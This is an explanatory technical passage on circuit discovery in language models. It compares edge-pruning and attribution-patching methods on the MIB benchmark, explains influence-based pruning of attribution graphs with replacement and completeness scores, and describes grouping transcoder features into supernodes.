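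Edge Pruning can also handle much larger models. Bhaskar and colleagues used it to look for circuits in CodeLlama-13B that evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and False". When the prompt gave only instructions, a circuit of 1,041 edges out of 3.88 million reached 79.25% accuracy, compared with 82% for the full model. When the prompt included worked examples, a circuit of 1,464 edges reached 87.25%, compared with 89.25%. But the two circuits gave the same answer as the full model only 90% and 91.25% of the time, so they made some different mistakes despite their similar accuracy. The search used 32 high-end GPUs, and they interpreted only a small region of the result by hand.

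Training the masks together can still remove backups. In the min(1, a + b) example, either edge alone reproduces the output perfectly, so a strong enough penalty on the number of edges will remove one of them.

Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, combine the two approaches. They first run EAP with a very low threshold, which removes only the edges that look least important, and then train masks on the remaining graph. The EAP scores also set the starting values of the masks. On the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small, with about 6% of the edges kept, the results were:

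| Method | Logit difference | KL divergence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 3.13 | not reported | 4 seconds |
| Edge Pruning | 3.48 | 0.190 | 2,921 seconds |
| Hybrid | 3.42 | 0.188 | 1,579 seconds |

The hybrid took 46% less time than Edge Pruning and lost little quality. It also kept four S-inhibition heads, which are attention heads that stop later heads from copying the repeated name. Their individual EAP scores are low because they work through other heads, so EAP alone missed some of them when producing a small circuit. Gu and colleagues tested only this one task and model, and they did not tune the EAP threshold.

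*MechRL* (2026) also starts from a filtered graph of GPT-2 small, but uses reinforcement learning to train a separate program to remove edges step by step. One such program, trained on twelve behaviours, found faithful circuits for all twelve and for a thirteenth it had not been trained on.

### How the methods compare on a common benchmark

The *MIB* benchmark tests these methods on the same tasks and models. Mueller and colleagues have each method produce circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, and plot faithfulness against size. They then calculate two numbers from the curve:

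- The circuit-model distance is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1. Lower is better, and 0 means that the circuits match the model at every size.
- The circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve. Higher is better, and it can exceed 1.

The table shows the circuit-model distance for the John and Mary task in four models and for a set of difficult school science questions in the largest of them. A dash means the method needed too much time or memory.

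| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B | Llama-3.1 8B, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Measured effect of every edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
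| Learned masks (not Edge Pruning) | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – | – |
| Attribution patching of whole nodes | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.69 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with blended inputs, the version described above, performs best on average across both measures. The version with blended activations mixes the clean and corrupted values inside the model, layer by layer, so it takes longer in deeper models. Scoring whole nodes performs poorly because keeping a node means keeping all of its outgoing edges, including those that don't contribute to the task.

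Measuring every edge's effect exactly worked best on GPT-2 small but much worse than EAP-IG on Qwen. Mueller and colleagues used fewer prompts for this method because it is slow, which may explain part of the gap. The method also tests each edge separately, so even perfect measurements can miss the effect of removing many edges together.

Plain EAP looks almost as good as EAP-IG in much of the table, but the circuit performance ratio separates them more clearly. For the John and Mary task, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports ratios of 1.20 for EAP and 1.85 for EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, and 1.29 and 3.20 on Gemma.

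Both measures are areas computed over the whole range of circuit sizes, so circuits small enough to read have little effect on either. If a method's circuits recovered nothing with fewer than 2% of the edges (about 650 in GPT-2 small) and matched the model perfectly above that, its circuit-model distance would be only 0.02.

### Choosing better edges from the same scores

The shared task was an open competition on this benchmark, and one team tried to improve the choice of edges without changing how EAP-IG scores them. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, noticed that some edges appear to help on one sample of prompts and hurt on another. In GPT-2 small on the John and Mary task, this was true of 9.1% of the edges with non-negligible scores. The team tested three selection rules:

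- Recalculate the scores on ten random resamples of the prompts, and drop edges whose scores are not reliably positive or reliably negative.
- Reserve a fixed share of the circuit for edges that help the task, because ranking by absolute value can admit too many that hurt it.
- Use integer programming, an optimisation method, to find the connected set of edges with the highest total score, instead of adding edges one at a time.

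The gains were modest. Combining the last two rules improved the circuit-model distance in four of six cases, for example from 0.0308 to 0.0294 on GPT-2 small, and worsened it in the other two. Combining the first and third rules also improved the performance ratio in four of six cases. Integer programming found circuits with much higher total scores than the step-by-step method did, but these circuits were hardly more faithful. The scores therefore seem to limit the result more than the search does.

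Another team in the competition averaged the scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and Edge Pruning. Arad and colleagues report that this combination had a performance ratio of 2.43 on GPT-2 small, up from 1.85 for EAP-IG with blended inputs. The circuit-model distance stayed at 0.03.

### What the last few percent cost

A circuit that recovers most of a behaviour can be fairly small, but recovering nearly all of it may take a large part of the model. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, measured this in a version of GPT-2 small that had been trained further on a billion tokens of ordinary web text. Elimadi scored the edges using EAP-IG with five steps, kept the k edges with the largest absolute scores, and measured faithfulness on 200 prompts for each task. The corrupted John and Mary prompts swap the two names.

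| Edges kept | Share of all edges | Faithfulness, John and Mary | Faithfulness, greater-than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.4% | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| 512 | 1.6% | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 3.1% | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 2,000 | 6.2% | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| 4,000 | 12.3% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 8,000 | 24.6% | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| 16,000 | 49.2% | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 32,491 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the John and Mary task, 1,000 edges are enough for 85% faithfulness, but 90% takes 4,000 and 95% takes 16,000, about half of the graph. These are the smallest tested sizes that reached each level, so the number needed for 95% is between 8,000 and 16,000. With 64 edges or fewer, faithfulness was negative, meaning the circuit did worse than the fully corrupted model. Elimadi suggests that ranking by absolute value had included edges that work against the right answer.

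The greater-than task needs far fewer edges for a rough match, and a circuit with 128 edges already has a faithfulness of 0.88. Adding edges can also make a circuit less faithful, as on this task, where faithfulness falls from 0.94 at 2,000 edges to 0.87 at 4,000.

The number of extra edges needed for the last few percent of faithfulness can differ between models on the same task. Elimadi also trained a version of the model to resist small, deliberately harmful changes to its inputs. It was just as accurate on the John and Mary task, but needed only 1,000 edges for 90% faithfulness and 2,000 for 95%. Three other models trained this way, all of which passed the study's robustness checks, also reached 95% with 2,000 edges. Elimadi ran the circuit search only once per model, on one set of prompts, so it is unclear how much the numbers would vary.

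The edge counts also depend on the search method. Elimadi got more faithful circuits overall by building them backwards from the output than by taking the top k edges. This method needed 16,000 edges to reach 95%, but a better search might find a smaller circuit.

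## Pruning attribution graphs by influence on the output

ACDC measures how much each edge matters by ablating it, and edge attribution patching estimates what ablation would do. In an attribution graph, every edge already has a weight, the direct effect of one node on another, so researchers can prune the finished graph without running the model again. But the weight of a single edge doesn't show how much it matters to the output. A feature with no direct edge to the output can still affect it through other features, and a strong edge is irrelevant if it leads to a feature that affects nothing. Ameisen and colleagues therefore rank nodes by influence, a node's share in the output summed over all paths through the graph.

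### How to calculate influence

The calculation has four steps:

1. Replace every edge weight with its absolute value, so that −2 counts the same as 2. (A variant sets negative weights to 0 instead.)
2. At each node, divide every incoming edge by the sum of all incoming edges. Inputs of 2, −1 and 1 become shares of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.
3. For each pair of nodes, add up the strengths of all paths from one to the other. A path's strength is the product of the shares along it.
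4. Add up each node's influence on the output tokens, weighting each token by its probability.

Matrix algebra does the third step all at once. Let A be the matrix of shares, with a row for each receiving node and a column for each sending node. Multiplying A by itself gives the total strength of all two-step paths between each pair, A³ does the same for three-step paths, and so on. The sum over all lengths is:

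B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Here I is the identity matrix. The sum ends because edges only run forward, so no path can be longer than the graph is deep.

The fourth step matters when the model gives several next tokens substantial probability. By default, the *circuit-tracer* library of Hanna and colleagues uses the ten most likely tokens, or fewer if a smaller set covers 95% of the probability. If a feature has an influence of 0.5 on a token with probability 0.6, and 0.1 on a token with probability 0.3, its score is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.33.

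A small graph shows the whole calculation. It has one input token, three features (F, G and H), two error nodes and one output token, whose probability is 1 for simplicity. The shares are:

- The output takes 0.60 from F, 0.35 from G and 0.05 from an error node.
- F takes 0.5 from H and 0.5 from the input token.
- G takes all of its input from the token.
- H takes 0.8 from the token and 0.2 from the other error node.

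| Node | Strength of its paths to the output | Influence | Running share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input token | 0.60 × 0.5 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.60 × 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.89 | 40% |
| F | 0.60 | 0.60 | 66% |
| G | 0.35 | 0.35 | 82% |
| H | 0.60 × 0.5 | 0.30 | 95% |
| Error node into H | 0.60 × 0.5 × 0.2 | 0.06 | 98% |
| Error node into the output | 0.05 | 0.05 | 100% |

H has nearly as much influence as G, although H has no direct edge to the output. Ameisen and colleagues found that a feature's influence predicts the effect of ablating it better than its activation or its direct edge to the output does.

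### Removing nodes, then edges

The algorithm ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the highest-ranked ones as long as their cumulative share of the total influence stays within a threshold, which is 80% by default. In the small graph, a threshold of 90% would keep the token, F and G and remove H.

Some nodes have to be exempt from pruning. Nothing comes after the output tokens, so their influence is 0 and pruning would remove them first. The input tokens also need to stay, because the graph is meant to trace the output back to them. The published pseudocode ranks error nodes with the other nodes, but *DifFRACT* (2026), which adapts the method to a diffusion model that processes text and images, keeps all error nodes so the reader can see where the explanation is missing.

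The second step prunes edges. An edge's score is its share of the receiving node's input, multiplied by that node's influence. If the receiving node is an output token, the algorithm uses the token's probability instead of its influence. The edge from H to F scores 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.30. An edge that supplies 90% of the input to a feature with an influence of 0.01 scores only 0.009. The algorithm keeps the highest-scoring edges until they account for 98% of the total score.

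Before scoring the edges, the algorithm recalculates the shares using only the remaining nodes. Once H is removed, the token supplies all of F's remaining input, so its edge to F counts as 1.0 instead of 0.5. Someone reading the pruned graph could wrongly conclude that the token alone activates F.

Ameisen and colleagues set their pruning thresholds by hand, trying to preserve the important paths while keeping the graph small enough to interpret, and they call the choice arbitrary. Other researchers often use the same or similar values. An example in the *circuit-tracer* paper uses thresholds of 0.8 for nodes and 0.95 for edges, but users can choose their own.

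The default thresholds of Ameisen and colleagues typically cut the number of nodes tenfold and the number of edges 500-fold. Most of the reduction in edges comes from removing nodes. A graph with a tenth of the nodes has about a hundredth of the possible edges, so the edge threshold cuts the number of edges only about another fivefold.

The same default thresholds can remove much less from other graphs, so they do not guarantee a readable one. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026) traced a 14-turn conversation using features that each describe a whole turn instead of a single token. Pruning reduced the graph from 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million edges to about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges, roughly a 6-fold reduction in nodes and a 95-fold reduction in edges. In *DifFRACT*, the reductions were only about 2.4-fold and 10-fold.

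Pruning a finished graph also wastes some computation, because building the graph takes a backward pass for every active feature, including those that pruning later removes. For longer prompts, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes build only the part they expect to keep. They start at the output, repeatedly compute the inputs of the most influential nodes found so far, and stop when they reach a set number of nodes. The algorithm treats nodes it has not yet explored as error nodes.

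### The replacement and completeness scores

Two scores measure how much of the computation a graph accounts for. Both range from 0 to 1, and both treat error nodes as unexplained.

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that goes back to the input tokens:

replacement = influence of input tokens / (influence of input tokens + influence of error nodes)

In the small graph this is 0.89 / (0.89 + 0.11) = 0.89.

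The completeness score looks at each node separately. It asks what share of the node's input comes from something other than an error node, and then averages these shares, giving more weight to nodes with more influence:

completeness = sum of (influence × explained share of input) / sum of influence

Only nodes with inputs count in this example, and the output has a weight of 1. The explained shares are 0.95 for the output, 1 for F, 1 for G and 0.8 for H. The weighted sum is 0.95 + 0.60 + 0.35 + 0.24 = 2.14, and the weights add up to 2.25, so completeness is 0.95.

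To score a pruned graph, researchers count the removed nodes as error nodes. Suppose pruning removes H. Half of F's input is then unexplained, and the only unbroken paths from the token run directly through F (0.30) and through G (0.35), so the replacement score drops from 0.89 to 0.65. Completeness becomes (0.95 + 0.60 × 0.5 + 0.35) / (1 + 0.60 + 0.35), or 0.82.

Completeness falls less because, as Ameisen and colleagues put it, it gives partial credit. The difference grows with path length. If every node in a graph gets 90% of its input from visible nodes, completeness is 0.9 however deep the graph is. The replacement score of a path three steps long would be 0.9³, or 0.73, and after seven steps it would be 0.48. A graph can therefore have a high completeness score, and individual steps that look well explained, even when few of its paths lead all the way back to the prompt.

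*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) reports scores for a hand-made diagram of the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The diagram contains 21 features from Gemma-2-2B, few enough to read in one sitting, and its completeness is 0.70. Its replacement score is only 0.30, so 70% of the influence on the output passes through something the diagram leaves out.

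A pruned graph's score also depends on how removed nodes are counted. Lindsey and colleagues add a removed feature's output to the error node at the same layer and token position before taking absolute values, so contributions with opposite signs can cancel. Suppose a node receives 0.6 from a feature that stays, 0.2 from one that pruning removes, and −0.2 from the error node. Before pruning, a fifth of the node's input is unexplained. After pruning, the combined error is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, and the node's input looks fully explained. Pruning can also increase the unexplained share, and nothing suggests that such cancellations dominate in practice, but small differences between two pruned graphs' scores may not mean much.

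### Why a threshold of 0.8 does not explain 80% of the behaviour

The default node threshold can be read as meaning that the graph explains 80% of what the model did, but only as a rough approximation, not a guarantee. Ameisen and colleagues offer a similar reading, which they qualify with "very roughly speaking".

The threshold is a share of the summed influence of all nodes, and this sum counts the same influence several times. In the small graph, the nodes' influence adds up to 2.25, although the output's inputs add up to 1. The influence that runs from the token through H and F to the output is included in the scores of all three nodes. Keeping 80% of the sum does not keep 80% of the paths, because removing a node breaks every path through it.

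In the small graph, the gap is large. A threshold of 0.9 removes H, which leaves a replacement score of 0.65. At the default of 0.8, the pseudocode also removes G, because G would take the running share to 82%. The only unbroken path left runs from the token through F. The replacement score falls to 0.30 and completeness to 0.56. A real graph has hundreds of nodes or more, so no single node at the cut-off has this much effect, but removing many weaker nodes can break just as many paths.

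Even the full graph leaves some of the influence on the output unexplained, because that influence comes from error nodes. Pruning can only add to the unexplained part. The algorithm also includes error nodes in the sum from which it calculates the threshold, so some of the influence it keeps may come from nodes that nobody can interpret.

Influence also differs from task performance and, unlike faithfulness, is not measured by an ablation test. A graph with a replacement score of 0.8 might contain everything the model needs to answer correctly, or it might lack one small but indispensable part.

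### What each extra node adds

Ameisen and colleagues published four versions of one graph to show the trade-off between size and completeness. The prompt was "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model had to complete with "SG".

| Node threshold | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

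The first pruning step, from 236 to 137 nodes, removes 99 nodes and lowers completeness by 0.04. The last step, from 55 to 27, removes only 28 nodes but lowers completeness by 0.12, about ten times as much per node. This is as expected, since the algorithm removes the least influential nodes first. It also means that the graph loses the most completeness per node at the sizes where it becomes easy to read.

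Completeness at the default threshold is 0.70 here, but no fixed formula relates the two. Ameisen and colleagues report that they can generally cut the number of nodes by a factor of ten with a 20% loss of completeness. In the main part of their paper, they describe this as a 20% reduction in "the behavior explained", which appears to refer to the completeness score, though it sounds like a claim about the model's performance.

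The table gives no replacement scores. For the reasons above, they would probably be lower and fall faster, so 0.70 makes the 55-node graph look better than its replacement score would.

### How much the graph depends on the thresholds

If the thresholds are arbitrary, a published graph partly reflects the researcher's choice of settings. Parekh (2026) tested how much a graph depends on this choice in *CIRCUS* by pruning the same graphs with different settings. The graphs came from 50 short factual prompts for Gemma-2-2B and 20 for Llama-3.2-1B.

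Parekh first varied both thresholds together, using node and edge thresholds of 0.6 and 0.95, 0.8 and 0.98, and 0.9 and 0.99. Each stricter graph is contained in the looser ones, so the three do not contradict each other, but they differ greatly in size. Across 20 prompts and three settings, only 2.5% of the edges found in any version were in all three, and 73% were in just one.

Parekh then moved the two thresholds in opposite directions. A setting of 0.6 for nodes and 0.99 for edges keeps few nodes but most of the connections between them, while 0.9 and 0.95 keeps more nodes but fewer of their connections. Across nine such settings, two graphs shared on average about a third of the edges that appeared in either one (0.33 for Gemma and 0.35 for Llama). Parekh chose these settings to produce different graphs, so two researchers who stay near the defaults would probably get more similar ones.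 Still, a single edge in a diagram is weak evidence unless it also appears under other settings.

Parekh suggests reporting only the edges that survive every setting. This leaves about one-fortieth as many edges as pooling all nine graphs, and on Gemma the surviving edges account for 81% of the total absolute edge weight in the full graph. That percentage counts a strong edge in full even if the node it leads to has hardly any influence on the output, so it is not comparable with the replacement or completeness score.

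### What influence leaves out

A looser threshold brings back nodes and edges that pruning has removed. It does not help with information that the influence calculation never had.

**Attention patterns.** Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph leaves out a feature's effect on where a head attends. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in what year World War II ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)", but it does not show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. The researchers then found three features that seem to mark the correct option. Interventions showed that these features play a crucial role, probably by attracting attention to that option.

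Pruning can make this gap harder to notice. In the acronym prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the word "National" has very little influence on the answer "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly through the attention patterns. Pruning may remove a low-ranked node like this, making it look as if the model ignored the word.

The graph contains only features that were active on the prompt, but a feature can also matter because something switched it off. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that lead it to respond that it can't answer, and features for well-known people suppress them. When a question is about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are inactive and have no node. Researchers found them by comparing that prompt with one about "Michael Batkin", an unfamiliar name. Researchers can add inactive features to the graph, but with tens of millions of candidates,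 they need some idea of where to look.

Influence is computed from the absolute values of edge weights, so, as in edge attribution patching, a feature that works against the answer can rank as high as one that supports it. Suppose a feature raises the output's logit by 1 along one path and lowers it by 1 along another. Its net effect is 0, but both paths add to its influence, so pruning may keep it and remove a feature with less influence but a nonzero net effect. Setting negative weights to 0 avoids this but ignores suppression.

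Absolute values also hide how close a feature came to being inactive. If a feature has inputs of 10 and −9.9, its net input is only 0.1, and a small change to either could make it inactive. After step 2, each input has a share of about 0.50, the same as if both had been positive.

The edges still have signs, so a reader can sometimes recover this information. In the graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", features related to basketball have positive edges to "basketball" and negative ones to "football". *circuit-tracer* can also build a graph for the difference between two tokens' logits, which makes it easier to see why the model ranked one answer above another. But according to Lindsey and colleagues, how to find the suppressive edges that mattered is an open question.

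### Comparing cross-layer transcoders, per-layer transcoders and neurons

How much pruning can preserve depends on the starting graph. Ameisen and colleagues built graphs of their 18-layer model from three kinds of nodes: features of cross-layer transcoders, features of per-layer transcoders, and neurons with activations above a threshold. They compared the unpruned graphs for 260 prompts. Switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores more than any other change to the method. Adding features also helped greatly, but with diminishing returns.

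The paper gives scores for one example, "Examiner interviews are available via", which continues with "telephone". It isn't entirely clear whether these scores describe the full graphs or the pruned versions shown in the paper.

| Nodes | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder, 10 million features | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders, 10 million features | 0.78 | 0.37 |

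The two graphs explain almost the same share of each node's input, but their replacement scores differ widely. Path length may account for nearly all of the difference. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. If those lengths also held here, and each step within a graph lost the same share, the replacement scores would be about 0.80^2.3 = 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 = 0.40.

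The cross-layer graph can score better without being more faithful to the original model. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph shows features for Copenhagen and Denmark activating each other through successive layers. The cross-layer graph condenses the Copenhagen features into the first layer, and the mutual reinforcement disappears. If the original model does use this reinforcement, the higher-scoring graph omits part of the mechanism.

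Lindsey and colleagues repeated the comparison on GPT-2, using transcoders with roughly equal numbers of parameters. This is a fairer test because a cross-layer transcoder has many more parameters than per-layer ones with the same number of features. The cross-layer transcoder still generally did better, as it did on Llama 3.2 1B, but they describe the per-layer results as not dramatically worse.

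They also found that a transcoder can imitate the model better and still produce a worse graph. They trained one set of GPT-2 transcoders further to make the replacement model's predictions match the original's. The KL divergence between the two fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also dropped slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. In another experiment, giving per-layer transcoders a linear connection from input to output reduced the reconstruction error but didn't improve the replacement scores on GPT-2. They think the connection passes on errors from earlier layers, which the replacement score counts as unexplained.

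Newer transcoders can score considerably higher than the example above. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness of about 0.95 for cross-layer transcoders on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. It does not specify whether the graphs were pruned before scoring, and the models and prompts differ from those in the example, so these scores are weak evidence of which transcoder is better.

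Neurons did worst when Ameisen and colleagues tested how sparse, accurate and interpretable each kind of node is. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, object that the tests included only neurons above an activation threshold and omitted the simplest alternative of using all neurons and letting the attribution method choose among them. They tried this on Llama 3.1 8B with sentences whose verb must agree with the subject, such as "The secretaries near the cars have".

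Arora and colleagues made the neuron circuits much smaller with two changes. Earlier comparisons often used the output vector of the MLP block, whose entries each mix many neurons. Using the neurons' own activations instead made the circuits about a hundred times smaller. They also replaced integrated gradients with a method that, like attribution graphs, freezes the nonlinear parts of the model and needs only one backward pass. About 200 neurons were then enough for almost perfect faithfulness. Sparse autoencoders are similar to transcoders, but they reconstruct an activation instead of imitating a block. Circuits made from their features were no smaller than the neuron circuits.

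These results come from ablations and do not include replacement scores, so they cannot settle whether neurons or cross-layer transcoders make better attribution graphs. (Arora and colleagues also report "completeness", but they use the word for the performance that remains after removing the circuit, where 0 is best.) One clear advantage of neurons is that a graph containing all of them has no reconstruction errors and thus no error nodes. Its replacement and completeness scores would both be 1 before pruning, and anything missing from the final graph would be missing because it was pruned.

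The disadvantage is that much has to be removed. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with high attribution scores and picked 23 by hand for their diagram. Edges are even harder to reduce. When they started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons in the verb task and pruned the edges, they needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness. They acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive neuron circuit is still too large for a person to interpret easily.

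### Sparse training or heavy pruning

To get a small graph, researchers can train the transcoder so that very few features are active on each token, or they can allow more active features and prune harder afterwards. In August 2025, Lindsey and colleagues published a test of which combination works best. They trained cross-layer transcoders for GPT-2 with different numbers of active features per token, pruned the resulting graphs with different thresholds, and compared the replacement scores of graphs that ended up equally sparse.

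For a given final size, moderate pruning scored higher than either leaving the graph of a very sparse transcoder unpruned or pruning a much denser graph very heavily. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that a transcoder should have about 5 to 10 times as many active features as the graph has after pruning. By that estimate, a researcher who wants about 10 features per token in the final graph should train a transcoder with 50 to 100 active features per token.

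A likely reason is that training and pruning select features by different criteria. Training limits the active features on every text before anyone has chosen an output to explain. If the limit is too tight, the transcoder reconstructs the model's activity less accurately, and the missing part ends up in error nodes that no later step can interpret. Pruning happens once the prompt and output are known, so it can drop features that are active but irrelevant to that output. But when it has to remove nearly everything, it also cuts features that the remaining paths depend on.

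The default settings of Ameisen and colleagues, which reduce the number of nodes tenfold, are at the upper end of this range. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they would still leave about 470 features for a 20-token prompt. Pruning further would make that graph smaller but less and less complete. The other option is to keep the features and draw several of them as one node.

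## Grouping features into supernodes by hand

The prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model continues with "DAG", shows why researchers group features. Ameisen and colleagues found three features active on the word "Digital", each of which responds to that word in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for the acronym, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. Combining them into one box labelled "Digital" makes the graph easier to read and discards little information on this prompt.

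A feature node stands for one feature at one token position. A supernode can therefore combine different features, the same feature at several positions, or both.

### Why near-duplicates survive pruning

Feature splitting is one source of near-duplicates. Where a small transcoder learns one feature for a concept, a larger one may learn several narrower ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. According to a figure in *Circuit Tracing*, one feature from a transcoder with 300,000 features was active on six of the prompts. In the transcoder with 30 million features, almost half of the "during" features were active on only one prompt. Larger transcoders reconstruct the model more accurately, so researchers who want smaller error nodes tend to get more near-duplicates.

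Near-duplicates also come from amplification. In many models, the length of residual stream vectors grows exponentially across layers. The model rescales each vector before using it, so older information fades unless later layers write it again. With per-layer transcoders, each repetition adds a node, and the graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" contained a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. Cross-layer transcoders avoid much of this repetition, but they still split concepts.

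It is often unclear whether near-duplicate features come from the model or from the transcoder. To find a rhyme for "bent", models appear to use features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es", along with features for the rhyme itself. Lindsey and colleagues do not know whether the model combines several rough rules or the transcoder has split one rule into pieces. Merging the features restores the original rule if the transcoder split it, but hides how the model finds the rhyme if the model combines several rules.

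Pruning can leave near-duplicate features in the graph because it ranks each node separately, and each duplicate may have enough influence to stay. It can also entirely remove a concept that is split across several features. Suppose six parallel features for one concept have an influence of 0.05 each, and the cut-off is 0.08. Pruning removes all six, although their combined influence is 0.30, and keeps an unrelated feature with an influence of 0.10. Researchers group only the features that remain, so they will not see the lost concept unless they prune again with a looser threshold.

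### How researchers choose the groups

The *circuit-tracer* library of Hanna and colleagues includes an interface for grouping features by hand. Clicking on a node shows which other nodes contribute most to it and which it affects most. For a feature, the interface also shows the texts that activate it most strongly and the output tokens it makes more or less likely. The user writes a label, pins important nodes to a separate panel, and combines pinned nodes that seem to have the same function. The pinned nodes form the final diagram. A forum post, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, describes the grouping as an intuitive process that researchers refine by trial and error.

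Ameisen and colleagues group features that are similar in at least one of three ways:

- **Contexts.** The features are active on similar text, like the three "Digital" features.
- **Direct effects on the output.** The features promote similar tokens. In the acronym graph, six features that promote an acronym starting with "D" form the supernode "say D_".
- **Edges.** The features receive input from similar nodes or act on similar nodes.

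Which similarities between features matter depends on the claim the researcher wants to make. The "Digital" features belong together in an explanation of the acronym, but if the task were to copy the word with its original capitalisation, the differences between them might matter most.

Some groups are much looser. For the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Ameisen and colleagues built one supernode from features sensitive to "Michael", an early feature for the full name, features for other celebrities, and features that respond to several unrelated concepts. One of these last features activates more strongly on the word "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". They include such features if some aspect is relevant to the prompt.

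Features in a supernode should also generally promote each other, and they should push later nodes in the same direction. *ADAG* (2026), which presents an automatic grouping method, reports that features with similar inputs often have opposite effects on the output. So two features that respond to "Michael Jordan" should not share a supernode if one promotes "basketball" and the other suppresses it.

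These rules leave much to the researcher's judgement, and *Circuit Tracing* calls supernodes a "not-very-principled abstraction". Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features automatically, but no method they tested could produce all the groupings they needed.

### How to calculate an edge between supernodes

Once the groups are fixed, a formula combines the edges between their members. For a source supernode S and a target supernode T, the merged edge is:

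edge(S → T) = sum over t of [ f(t) × sum over s of A′(t, s) ] / sum over t of f(t)

The terms are:

- **s and t** are the individual nodes in S and T.
- **A′(t, s)** is the share of t's input that comes from s.
- **f(t)** is the external fraction, the share of t's input that comes from outside T.

The formula adds up the contributions of all source nodes, then takes a weighted average over the target nodes. Suppose T has two features with external fractions of 1.0 and 0.5, and they receive 0.4 and 0.2 of their input from S. The merged edge is:

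(1.0 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2) / (1.0 + 0.5) = 0.5 / 1.5 ≈ 0.33

Weighting by external fractions keeps amplification within a supernode from weakening the edges that start a chain. Suppose a "Copenhagen" supernode has three features. The first gets all its input from the token "Copenhagen". The other two each get 0.9 of their input from earlier features in the group and 0.1 from the token. A simple average of the token's shares would be (1.0 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.40, which makes the token look like a minor cause. Weighting each share by the feature's external fraction gives (1.0 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.1) / 1.2 = 0.85.

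The merged edges from all outside sources don't have to add up to 1. In the first example, they add up to (1.0 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 1.5, or about 0.83. The remaining 0.17 is input from the group's own members.

Different connections can produce the same merged edge. If S supplied 0.5 of the first target feature's input and none of the second's, the edge would still be 0.5 / 1.5 ≈ 0.33, even though S would then affect only one of the two features.

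The features in a supernode should act in the same direction because opposing edges cancel when the formula adds them up. Using absolute values does not solve this, since edges of 0.3 and −0.3 would then add up to 0.6 and look like one strong effect.

The strength of a supernode's outgoing edges depends partly on how many features it contains. Ameisen and colleagues tested the supernodes in the acronym graph by reversing the sign of their features' activations. Reversing "say _A" had only a minor effect on the output, partly because that supernode contains a single feature, but the effect was clearer when they made the intervention five times as strong. A supernode's edges will also be too weak if a researcher misses some of the features that belong in it, so a thin arrow can mean that the group is incomplete.

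### How much of the graph hand-made diagrams cover

The replacement and completeness scores measure what a diagram leaves out. They depend only on which features the diagram includes, so merging two of those features into one supernode changes neither score, even though it hides information.

Few hand-made diagrams have published coverage scores. One that does is the Dallas diagram, which groups 21 features into five supernodes to explain why Gemma-2-2B answers "Austin". Birardi and Paulo report that its completeness is 0.70 but its replacement score is only 0.30.

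The difference between these scores is about what one would expect from the length of the explanation. If every step kept 70% of the influence, 0.34 of it would remain after three steps and 0.24 after four. A path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and the output has about that many steps.

Birardi and Paulo's own graph for this prompt had 1,182 features at the threshold they chose. If the annotators started from a similar graph, the diagram includes less than 2% of its features. This comparison is rough, because the annotators may have used a different transcoder or threshold.

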